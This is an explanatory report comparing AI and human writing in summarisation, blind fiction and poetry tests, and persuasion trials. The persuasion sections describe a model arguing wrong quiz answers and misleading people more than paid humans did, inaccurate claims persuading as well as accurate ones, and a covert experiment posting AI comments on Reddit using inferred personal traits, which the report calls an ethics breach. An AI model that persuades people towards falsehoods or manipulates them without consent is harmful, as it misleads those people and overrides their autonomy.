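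The styles were easy to tell apart. Instruct Davinci copied runs of words from the article averaging about 12 words, while the freelancers' runs averaged about 2. One annotator had also written summaries for the study, mostly in their own words, but chose the model's summaries 57% of the time. If other writers are like this one, training on people's choices can move a model towards a style that they would not write in themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be an advantage of learning from human feedback over imitation, but say it needs more analysis.

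Their results can't show what preference training contributed, because OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained Instruct Davinci. The comparison with plain GPT-3 doesn't isolate that contribution either. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the largest pretrained GPT-3 scored 2.65 for coherence when simply asked for a summary, while Instruct Davinci scored 4.15. With five example summaries in the prompt, the pretrained model scored 3.95, so much of the difference came from whether the model did the task it was given.

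A 50-word news summary also leaves little room for a better writer to stand out. Human writers did clearly better than a trained model on a much longer task, summarising entire novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to do this using demonstrations and comparisons in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, and its summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

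### Judges who resemble the trainers

The Reddit posters had never seen the criteria raters used to judge their summaries, while the preference-trained models had learned from tens of thousands of judgments based on those criteria. Raters trained in the same way as those who made these judgments then chose between the summaries. The models' win rate therefore partly measures how well each side met criteria that only the models had been trained to meet. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) raises a similar problem. It reports that people preferred a model's consensus statements to the opinions of individual group members, but those members were not necessarily trying to speak for the group.

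WebGPT's comparison with contractors was fairer in this respect, because the instructions for writing answers and for judging them stressed much the same qualities. But the raters again followed the procedure that had produced the reward model's training data, and about half of that data came from five contractors, so the model may have learned the tastes of a small group. The best evidence that its answers appealed to people outside that group comes from the Reddit test, which used new raters but compared the model with weaker human answers.

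### Recent studies, and what a new one would need

A brief search turned up no study from 2025 or 2026 in which the same readers judged all three kinds of text. Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) came close in *LLUMI*. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to reply to posts on a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. They used supervised fine-tuning on well-rated comments, then DPO on pairs built largely from users' votes. People recruited online rated the DPO model's replies well above the original Reddit comments, with averages of 4.36 versus 2.93 for empathy and 4.47 versus 3.15 for safety.

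Kim and colleagues did not rate replies from the supervised model, so the study can't show what DPO added. DPO may not account for all of the advantage. In some training pairs, popular human comments were labelled as better than the supervised model's own replies, so training on those pairs pushed the model towards human comments. GPT-5-nano, an OpenAI model without this Reddit training, also scored far above the comments. Much of the Mistral model's polish may have come from training it received before Kim and colleagues began.

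Other recent experiments compared models with each other but not with human writers. In *Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation* (2025), annotators ranked paraphrases from four models. They ranked a DPO model first 40% of the time according to the text, or 49% according to a figure caption, and a supervised model first 33% of the time. *HPS* (2025) describes a test in which 20 people rated how a supervised model and three models trained with variants of DPO answered 30 prompts.

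A new study could start from one pretrained model and divide a budget equally between example texts by skilled writers and comparisons between model outputs. None of the examples should come from preference-trained chatbots. Other skilled writers would produce the human texts, with the same brief, sources and word limit as the models, and enough time to revise. If the system can choose among several drafts, the writers or their editor should be able to do the same.

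The readers should not have taken part in the training and should not know who wrote each text. They would compare every pairing, including the supervised model against the human writers, a comparison that WebGPT left out. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability requires about 800 independent comparisons at the usual significance threshold, and more if the same few readers or writers account for many of them. For summaries and answers, researchers could also test what readers understood from each text and check its claims against sources that the writer or model did not choose.

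## Blind tests of AI and human prose with readers

A skilled writer has more chance to stand out in a story, poem or advertisement than in a 50-word news summary. Several teams have asked readers to judge such writing without reliable knowledge of the author, either by not saying who wrote a text or by attaching author labels at random. Ordinary readers have usually preferred the AI text by a modest margin, while trained writers have preferred human prose unless the model had been trained on a particular author's books.

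### Three stories and their AI versions

For *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University took three short stories by human authors from literary magazines and anthologies. ChatGPT generated a version of each, as the Beijing News reports in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). Each participant read one of the six stories. The researchers told half the participants that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of which had actually written it, and asked them all to rate its quality and how absorbing it was.

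Press reports give different sample sizes, partly because the study grew. The preprint lists 1,498 adults in this experiment, while reports on the journal version give 1,682. Another 905 people took part in two follow-up experiments.

Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that participants rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher than the human-written ones for quality and 8% higher for engagement. For comparison, Cheng and colleagues found that a chatbot's quality ratings were 9% higher when it took the user's side in a quarrel. Stories scored higher when participants believed that a person had written them, so the highest ratings went to ChatGPT's stories with a human label. The researchers used both labels on both kinds of story, so the labels can't explain ChatGPT's overall lead.

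The experiment had many readers but only three pairs of stories. If ChatGPT's versions were generally no better than the originals, and each had an even chance of winning, ChatGPT would still win all three pairs one time in eight. Having many readers makes the result more certain for these stories, but testing whether it holds for others would require more stories.

ChatGPT also started from a published author's story, so it did not have to find a subject or a situation worth writing about. The comparison therefore tests retelling more than invention. A human editor who rewrote the same stories to be clearer might also have beaten the originals.

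Experiments differ on whether AI stories are more absorbing than human ones. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes research in which ChatGPT's stories came close to human ones and were as persuasive, but drew readers in less.

In the Villanova follow-ups, each participant read one human story and one ChatGPT story on a similar theme and guessed where each came from. According to a Russian report, *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (2026), 424 people in one experiment were right 39.93% of the time, and 481 people in the other were right 51.97% of the time, about what guessing would produce. The first figure is too far below 50% to be chance. Those readers evidently noticed a difference between the stories but mistook ChatGPT's for the human one.

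People who said they knew a lot about AI did better at this task, while people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. Recognising a chatbot's prose may depend more on having read a lot of it than on literary knowledge.

### Labels

The preference for a human label appears in much larger experiments. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants in total. Participants read poems and stories from ChatGPT, and those who learned that AI was involved enjoyed the same text less. Justin Berg, one of the researchers, says in University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that his team tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty.

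Weisberg suggests that readers value authenticity, and the Michigan participants did rate AI-labelled work as less authentic. According to Arab48's *القرّاء يفضّلون قصص "تشات جي بي تي" رغم تحيّزهم للكتّاب* (2026), participants in the Villanova study who felt more positive about AI gave higher ratings to stories they believed ChatGPT had written. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* reports that language models acting as judges also prefer human writers. It cites earlier research in which people found a metaphor more meaningful when they thought it came from a famous poet rather than a computer program.

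Readers may judge advertising differently from stories. In Zhang and Gosline (2023), participants who did not know the source rated advertising copy from AI higher than copy from human experts. Telling participants the source raised the ratings of human copy without lowering those of AI copy, which narrowed the gap but did not reverse it. People who look for an author's experience in a story may not care who wrote an advertisement.

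Blind tests therefore measure the appeal of the text alone, which makes them the right test of writing quality but a poor forecast of what people will choose when they know the source. Sales figures are consistent with the effect of labels. Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* mentions a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, of more than 14,000 self-published books. Books with signs of AI generation sold less than their human-written counterparts. But people who publish AI-written books may also spend less on covers, editing and publicity, so the prose may not be the reason.

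### Bestselling novelists and a newspaper quiz

Two informal tests used better-known writers. In August 2025, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence put eight stories of about 350 words each on his blog, four by AI and four by himself, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron. Lawrence (2025) says the four writers have sold around 15 million books between them. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, the 964 voters could not reliably tell which stories were by AI, and on average rated the AI stories higher.

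The voters were mostly keen readers of fantasy novels, so the result doesn't come from people who seldom read. But the writers had made their names with long novels, not 350-word sketches. Lawrence says his audience doesn't much like short stories, and that the shorter a story is, the harder it is to tell well. He is sure the humans would have won if he could have persuaded people to read eight 20,000-word novellas.

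In March 2026, *The New York Times* ran a quiz with five pairs of passages, one in each pair by a well-known author and the other by Claude Opus 4.5. *Problems with AI prose*, an essay posted soon afterwards, explains that Claude received the human passage and instructions to "craft its own version using its own voice." More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI text. Readers split evenly between a passage from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* and Claude's version.

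The quiz was not a scientific study. People chose to take it, perhaps because they already had views about AI, and it had only five pairs of passages. With 86,000 readers, the random sampling error is well under one percentage point, but a large sample doesn't correct for unusual passages or readers. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the journalist Max Read calls the quiz "a deeply defective experiment", but he still thinks most people would struggle to identify well-prompted AI writing and would probably think it reads better.

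As in the Villanova study, the AI worked from the text it was competing against. A passage from the middle of a novel also depends on what came before it. McCarthy's readers reach most of his paragraphs after many pages of getting used to his rhythm, whereas Claude could write a passage that made sense on its own.

### Trained writers and general readers

The most careful of these comparisons is by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They hired 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 per passage. The writers were asked for up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Marilynne Robinson. They received 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what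 should happen in the passage. They could take as long as they liked.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Chakrabarty and colleagues then made 150 pairs of one human passage and one AI passage. Three of the MFA writers and 19 college-educated general readers judged each pair without knowing who wrote what, and the writers never judged their own work. They chose which passage was better written and, when shown the original author's passage, which was closer to its style.

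For a second condition, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut them into extracts of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each extract, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write the extracts from their descriptions. This was supervised fine-tuning, which did not use choices between better and worse outputs. The researchers left the passages that the writers had been asked to emulate out of the training data, and checked that the models did not copy their training text word for word.

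The table shows the results. The percentages for the prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios.

| Readers and condition | Better written, odds ratio | AI passage chosen | Closer in style, odds ratio | AI passage chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, prompted AI | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| General readers, prompted AI | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| MFA writers, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
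| General readers, fine-tuned AI | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

These odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds that readers choose the AI passage by the odds that they choose the human one. In a choice between two passages, the second number is the reciprocal of the first, so the division squares the odds. If readers choose the AI passage 70% of the time, the ordinary odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33, and the reported ratio is about 5.4. An odds ratio of 0.13 means that experts chose the human passage nearly three times, not eight times, as often as the prompted AI's.

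*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper with 28 expert and 131 lay judges, reports a wider margin. Its experts preferred human writing to prompted AI in 82.7% of cases, but preferred fine-tuned AI to human writing in 62%. In both papers, experts clearly preferred human writing to prompted AI, and fine-tuning reversed this. Their preference for fine-tuned AI is less certain, since the larger paper's 95% confidence interval for writing quality runs from about 52% to 63%.

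The reversal also held for most individual authors. With both groups of readers pooled, the fine-tuned AI won more than half of the quality judgements for 28 of the 30 authors. Fine-tuning gave AI a larger share than prompting did for 24 of the 30, and the median change across all 30 was a gain of 13 percentage points. The AI did not imitate authors with more published work any better.

### What changed the experts' minds

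GPT-4o had already been through OpenAI's post-training, including preference training, when it lost to the MFA writers. It still lost when given 20 sample extracts and a description of the style, but not after training on examples of an author's prose. In this experiment, learning to imitate an author added what experts had found lacking in the model's writing after preference training.

This fits the view that preference training leaves a model with a house style that skilled readers dislike, and counts against the view that models come to write better than people because raters reward good writing. Even the general readers, whose taste is presumably closer to an average rater's, chose the AI passages more often with fine-tuning (70%) than without it (57%). So, at least for literary prose, assistants' default style was not the one ordinary readers liked most. Raters who compare chatbot answers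 mostly judge explanations and advice, so they have little reason to reward a good imitation of a novelist like Marilynne Robinson.

In theory, a model trained to imitate can at best match its examples, and the fine-tuned models may well have stayed within that limit. They were trained on the work of authors who had won major prizes, but they competed against talented writers near the start of their careers who were imitating those authors. A model could therefore write less well than Rushdie and still beat a graduate student imitating him. Readers used the original passages only as a guide to style, and did not vote on whether the AI passages were better than the originals.

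The experiment also does not show that preference training was useless or harmful. The fine-tuned models were copies of GPT-4o, which had learned to follow detailed instructions partly through that training, and this skill may have helped them keep to the plot. Researchers would have to train GPT-4o's pretrained version on the same books to isolate the effect of preference training, and OpenAI has not released that version. Some of the assistant's style may also come from earlier supervised fine-tuning on chatbot answers.

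Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram scored as more clearly AI, whereas the score made little difference to general readers' choices. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that clichés account for about 16% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices, and that the three features of style they measured, including clichés, together account for about 25%, leaving most of it unexplained.

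The experts may also have recognised the AI passages. The researchers hid who wrote each passage, but an obvious chatbot style reveals the source, and people enjoy a text less once they believe AI wrote it. That belief could explain some of the experts' dislike of prompted passages. Fine-tuning would then have helped both by improving the prose and by making its source harder to recognise. A study could help separate these effects by asking readers to guess the source of each passage after choosing, though readers may guess that a passage is AI's because they dislike it.

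### Easy reading

Weisberg thinks ChatGPT's stories did well because they were smoother and easier to read. The AI versions usually stated their themes outright, while the human authors left readers to infer them from what the characters said and did.

Porter and Machery (2024) gave people who were not poetry experts a mix of AI poems and poems by Shakespeare, T. S. Eliot and other well-known poets. Participants identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare* quotes one participant who said an Eliot poem made no sense and did not come from someone with feelings.

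If people like what they understand quickly and expect human writing to be clear, they will rate the AI text higher and mistake it for the human one. Both happened with the poems and in the Villanova experiment with 40% accuracy. This would also explain why general readers preferred prompted AI text but experts, who are used to working out what a passage implies, did not.

But none of these researchers changed how easy a text was while keeping its author the same. AI and human texts differ in many ways besides difficulty, and any of those could explain readers' preferences. Researchers could test this directly by having the human writers produce a second version that states its themes plainly, and the model a second version that leaves them unstated, then asking readers to compare all four. If readers preferred the plain versions regardless of who wrote them, ease would be the better explanation.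 Results from fine-tuned models suggest ease isn't the only reason, since general readers liked AI text more after the models were trained to write like Han Kang or Annie Ernaux, who aren't known for stating things plainly.

Preference training could plausibly favour text that is easy to read, because a rater who compares two answers quickly has reason to choose the clearer one. The poetry and story experiments can't confirm this, since pretraining and supervised fine-tuning may also teach a model to write plainly. Being easy to read is also a strength in much writing. If readers have to work out the meaning of an advertisement or a set of instructions, the writer has usually failed them.

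### Short texts and the choice of human writers

Almost all the texts in these tests were short. The MFA writers' passages were at most 450 words long, and Lawrence's stories were about 350. Readers can judge the rhythm, imagery and clarity of passages this short, but not whether a plot stays coherent or a character changes believably over 300 pages. Preference training should also work best on short texts.

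Chakrabarty and colleagues defend their use of short passages by pointing out that any longer work has to sustain the same voice and quality. They also say that the models they tested could not yet keep a long narrative coherent without human help. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so they may now manage longer narratives. A win over 450 words shows that AI can write a good page, but no one has yet run a blind test with whole novels to find out whether readers would want to keep reading.

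The quality of the human writing also varies. *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024) compared GPT-4's stories with Reddit stories, mostly by amateurs. As with summaries, a model can look much better than people who weren't trying very hard. But weak human writing can't explain all of AI's wins with general readers. The Villanova stories came from literary magazines and anthologies, Lawrence used famous authors, and the MFA writers had been picked for their skill and had unlimited time.

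A likelier problem is that the human writers were often good at something other than the task. Novelists wrote sketches, MFA students wrote in other people's voices, and a quiz used a passage McCarthy had written for his novel *Blood Meridian*, while ChatGPT and Claude wrote to the test's exact instructions. A fairer test would commission specialists in the form and let them write for the readers who will judge them.

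### Experts' taste and everyone else's

The MFA readers agreed with each other far more than the general readers did, which gives some support for treating the experts' judgement as correct and the general readers' as mistaken. On Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the MFA readers scored 0.41 for the quality of prompted passages and the general readers scored 0.08. After fine-tuning, the figures were 0.67 and 0.12. The experts evidently applied something like a common standard, while the general readers disagreed about nearly every pair and only leaned towards AI on average.

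But the MFA readers may have agreed because they had learned the same rules in similar programmes. The same 28 people also wrote the human entries, which gave the human writers an advantage: they knew from their own workshops what readers with that training admire, while a prompted chatbot had only the instructions. In OpenAI's summarisation experiments, the models had the advantage, because they had learned from judgements like those of the raters who assessed them.

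The two groups were asked the same question but judged different things. An MFA reader's choice is good evidence about craft as literary editors and teachers understand it, while a general reader's choice is better evidence about what most book buyers would enjoy for a page. In this experiment, the prompted models beat skilled human writers if "compelling" means that ordinary readers prefer a text, but lost to them if it means well written by professional standards.

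Experts have also read far more than general readers, which may make them tire of familiar phrases sooner. If so, general readers could come to share their judgement after years of reading chatbot prose. A study could test this by having general readers read AI fiction for a month and then repeat the comparison.

The experts' standard doesn't reliably distinguish human prose from AI prose. Some of the writers who had preferred AI passages told Chakrabarty and Dhillon in interviews that learning this had shaken their confidence in their taste. Digital Trends reports that readers online accused three of the five winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and that a detection tool's results supported the accusations. A separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. If the accusations are correct, experienced judges chose AI-written stories over human ones.

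### No version without preference training

None of these tests of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini included the same model before preference training, so they can't show that preference training made readers like the text. A pretrained model was trained on an enormous number of published stories and might continue one very well, even though it would be a poor assistant.

*Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020) is the nearest thing to a test of a model without preference training. It used poems from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from before such training became standard. Participants could not tell GPT-2's poems from human ones when people had picked out the best, but they could when the poems were picked at random. GPT-2 could therefore write some short poems that passed for human, but people had to find them. The study does not show whether preference training makes readers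 like a text more. Comparing these poems with ChatGPT's would not show that either, because the models also differ in size and training data.

Developers of open models often release both the pretrained and the finished version, so researchers could run the missing comparison without a company's help. They could give both versions the opening of an unpublished story, ask a human writer to continue it too, and have readers compare the three continuations. If readers liked the pretrained version's continuation as much as the finished version's, preference training could not be the reason they preferred AI fiction.

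## Persuasion experiments against human persuaders

Persuading readers is a harder test than entertaining them, because the text has to shift an attitude they already hold or get them to do something. In recent trials, chatbots have done this better than skilled people. Most of those wins came in live typed conversations, where a machine can write far faster than a person.

### Ratings and measured change

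In some persuasion studies, readers only rate how convincing a message seems. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that such ratings can overstate a message's effect, partly because people give answers they think others will approve of. A reader can also find the case for a carbon tax well made and still oppose the tax as strongly as before.

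The measured effect of persuasion is the change in agreement beyond any change in a control group. If agreement rises by 15 points on a 100-point scale after the persuasion and by 2 in the control group, the measured effect is 13 points. People may still change their answers to please the researchers, so a second survey months later, or a decision about real money, is better evidence.

In *Leading and Misleading*, a conference poster, Hayes and Meader (2026) gave AI and human authors the same prompt. The AI texts did better than the human texts on every measure, but their lead was smaller on changes in attitude and behaviour.

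### Debate champions and canvassers

The largest test against skilled people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, with colleagues. It covers four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

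The human persuaders came from four groups:

- 132 randomly chosen workers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies.
- 87 of the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 Prolific workers.
- 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions.
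- 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

The debaters chose the ten proposals they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Everyone except the random workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and were instructed to persuade by supplying information.

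| Persuaders | Shift in attitude, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI moved attitudes by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the persuader's group. Even the best individual persuaders seem to have been less effective than AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments, and the largest was 4 points below the AI average.

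Forty-three debaters returned for a rematch after eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by 1 point, which is within the range of chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points, down from 6.0 when each experiment is compared with its own AI results. So access to the AI's instructions was not enough for people to match it.

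The trial has limits that favour the AI. Everyone had to type, so the human persuaders could not use their voice, face or bearing. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI text out of the human messages, which also stopped them from pasting in prepared answers. The persuaders were strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor might do better. The participants had also agreed to a long, paid chat, which few people targeted by a campaign would do.

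### Donations and later attitudes

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence, so Claude's effect was a little over three times as large.

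That ratio is imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of 14.7 pence is much more certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave were more generous. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, which is evidence against the idea that AI is better with facts but people are better at warmth. But giving pence from a bonus is a small sacrifice, so the result may not carry over to a monthly direct debit.

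In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the participants again. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 replied, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, because it lasted long after the session. When the participants in the donation experiment received a new bonus, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

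### Paid persuaders in a quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used questions with right and wrong answers. They recruited 1,242 people, of whom 888 took a ten-question quiz and 354 tried to influence quiz takers by chat. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer. Quiz takers earned more for correct answers, and persuaders earned more when quiz takers chose the assigned answer. Some quiz takers chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a human persuader, and others worked alone.

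| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right one | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude helped them more than the human persuaders did when it argued for correct answers, and misled them more when it argued for wrong ones. The human persuaders had a financial incentive but no special skill or preparation, and they wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70.

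Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each later question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed its advice less often, while a similar experience with a human persuader made no clear difference. A second model, DeepSeek v3, also lost influence as the quiz went on. It had no significant lead over people overall, although it was better at arguing for wrong answers. The comparison between DeepSeek and people is weaker because Liu and colleagues reused the human results from the first experiment.

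### GPT-4 and personal information

A model may also gain an advantage by adapting its case to the person it is talking to. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, tested this in short online debates. The 900 participants argued with a person or with GPT-4 on topics about which people hold weak, moderate or strong opinions. Some opponents received information about the participant's gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation. According to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, participants rated a proposition such as whether students should wear uniforms, argued for a randomly assigned side through four stages, and rated the proposition again.

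With the personal information, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. The paper also gives this result as 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement (odds of 1.812 to 1 are equivalent to a 64.4% chance). The confidence interval runs from about 56% to 72%. Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* wrongly describes GPT-4 as "64.4% more persuasive". It also reports that without the information, GPT-4 did about as well as people.

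Personal details may have mattered more for GPT-4 than they do for newer models. In the trial with debaters and canvassers, the AI persuaders won with general instructions to provide information. In the Reddit experiment described below, adding details about the user made almost no difference.

### Averages near zero

Reviews that pool many experiments have found no general advantage for AI. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI was as persuasive as humans overall but worse at changing what people intended to do. The review covered many kinds of agents, including virtual assistants and robot journalists, and appeared in August 2023, so it is weak evidence about current chatbots.

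Hölbling and colleagues included only studies that directly compared language models with people. They found seven, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates of the difference in persuasiveness. The average was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. But the estimates varied widely, and about 76% of that variation was beyond what chance would explain, so the average combines situations in which models do better with others in which they do worse.

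Their search ended in May 2025, before any of the experiments with debaters and canvassers. The newest model it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five of the 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven estimates tested a single message rather than a conversation. Two measured only how effective the message seemed, because no better measure was available. The near-zero average already includes some of the best-known results in which AI beat humans, among them an early version of the quiz experiment and the GPT-4 debates.

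The review by Hölbling and colleagues gives only weak support to the idea that newer models and conversation account for AI's recent wins. The difference between single messages and conversations was small and not significant. It became large when they adjusted for the language model and the subject at the same time, but the same adjustment made GPT-3 look more persuasive than GPT-4. They warn that with only 12 estimates, such an analysis can fit chance patterns in the data.

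The strength of the human opponents also matters, but it cannot explain why AI did better in the later trial. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, one of the pooled studies, found that single messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 changed support for policies about as much as messages by members of the public. It suggested that political consultants or professional campaigners might beat the models. In the trial with debaters, AI still led the debaters by 4.6 points, down from 8.2 against random workers. *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics*, a review from April 2026, still put models roughly level with untrained people, which fits the older experiments but is too low for the newest ones.

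### The covert Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView without telling its users. People on this forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply leads them to reconsider, even in part, they award it a "delta". The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* reports the results.

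A program assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version saw only the post. The personalised version also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. Both of these versions used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The "community aligned" version was a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the system wrote 16 replies and an AI judge chose one by knockout tournament.

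| Version | Comments that earned a delta | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human comments | 2.7% | – | – |

The percentiles compare each version with people who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The experts among them had also earned at least 30 deltas before that. These commenters are a better benchmark than the forum's average, which includes many low-effort comments.

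Even so, these figures are rough. The team commented on 1,061 posts but kept only 478 for analysis, because the rest were later deleted. If the three groups were about equal in size, the generic version earned around 27 deltas and the community-aligned version around 14. Like WebGPT's system, the AI also had the advantage of submitting the best of several drafts, in this case 16. A delta is a user's public statement that a reply was persuasive, and the study didn't measure users' views before and after. However, the users who awarded deltas weren't trying to please a researcher.

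The weaker result for the community-aligned version matters most here. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on novelists' books had helped it win over expert readers, but fine-tuning it on successful forum comments produced about half the success rate of the unmodified assistants. One possible reason is that imitation pulled the model towards the level of its examples, which were good by the forum's standards but no better than what experienced users wrote. Another is that the generic version could choose among drafts from three different models. The confidence intervals also overlap slightly. Still, the result does not support the idea that an assistant's usual manner makes it less persuasive, or that it would persuade more people if it sounded more like them.

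The experiment breached research ethics. The forum's users had not agreed to take part, believed they were arguing with people, and in some cases had their ethnicity and politics inferred from their posts. The researchers state in the abstract that the university's ethics committee approved the study, that a researcher checked every comment for harmful content, and that they would tell the community when the experiment ended. The committee's approval did not replace the users' consent. The abstract was written while the experiment was still running and is not a peer-reviewed paper, so its numbers should count for less than those from the other trials.

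### Speed, facts and patience

In the trial with debaters, an AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI persuaders to the debaters' pace and had them write messages of about the same length. This reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points and left it about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The test changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more.

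The researchers think the number of factual claims in a conversation mattered most. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

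The number of claims can't fully explain persuasion, however. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to a little under 5. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and persuaded no better. Claims may persuade more when a person chooses them well, or their number may partly reflect something else, such as the impression of a strong case. Participants could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Inaccurate claims were linked to about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of them were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

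Patience explains little of the AI's advantage over human persuaders. The slowed AI kept people talking for 6.4 exchanges, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, but the extra exchanges didn't make it more persuasive. Tiredness doesn't explain the advantage either, because the human persuaders didn't become less effective over a series of conversations.

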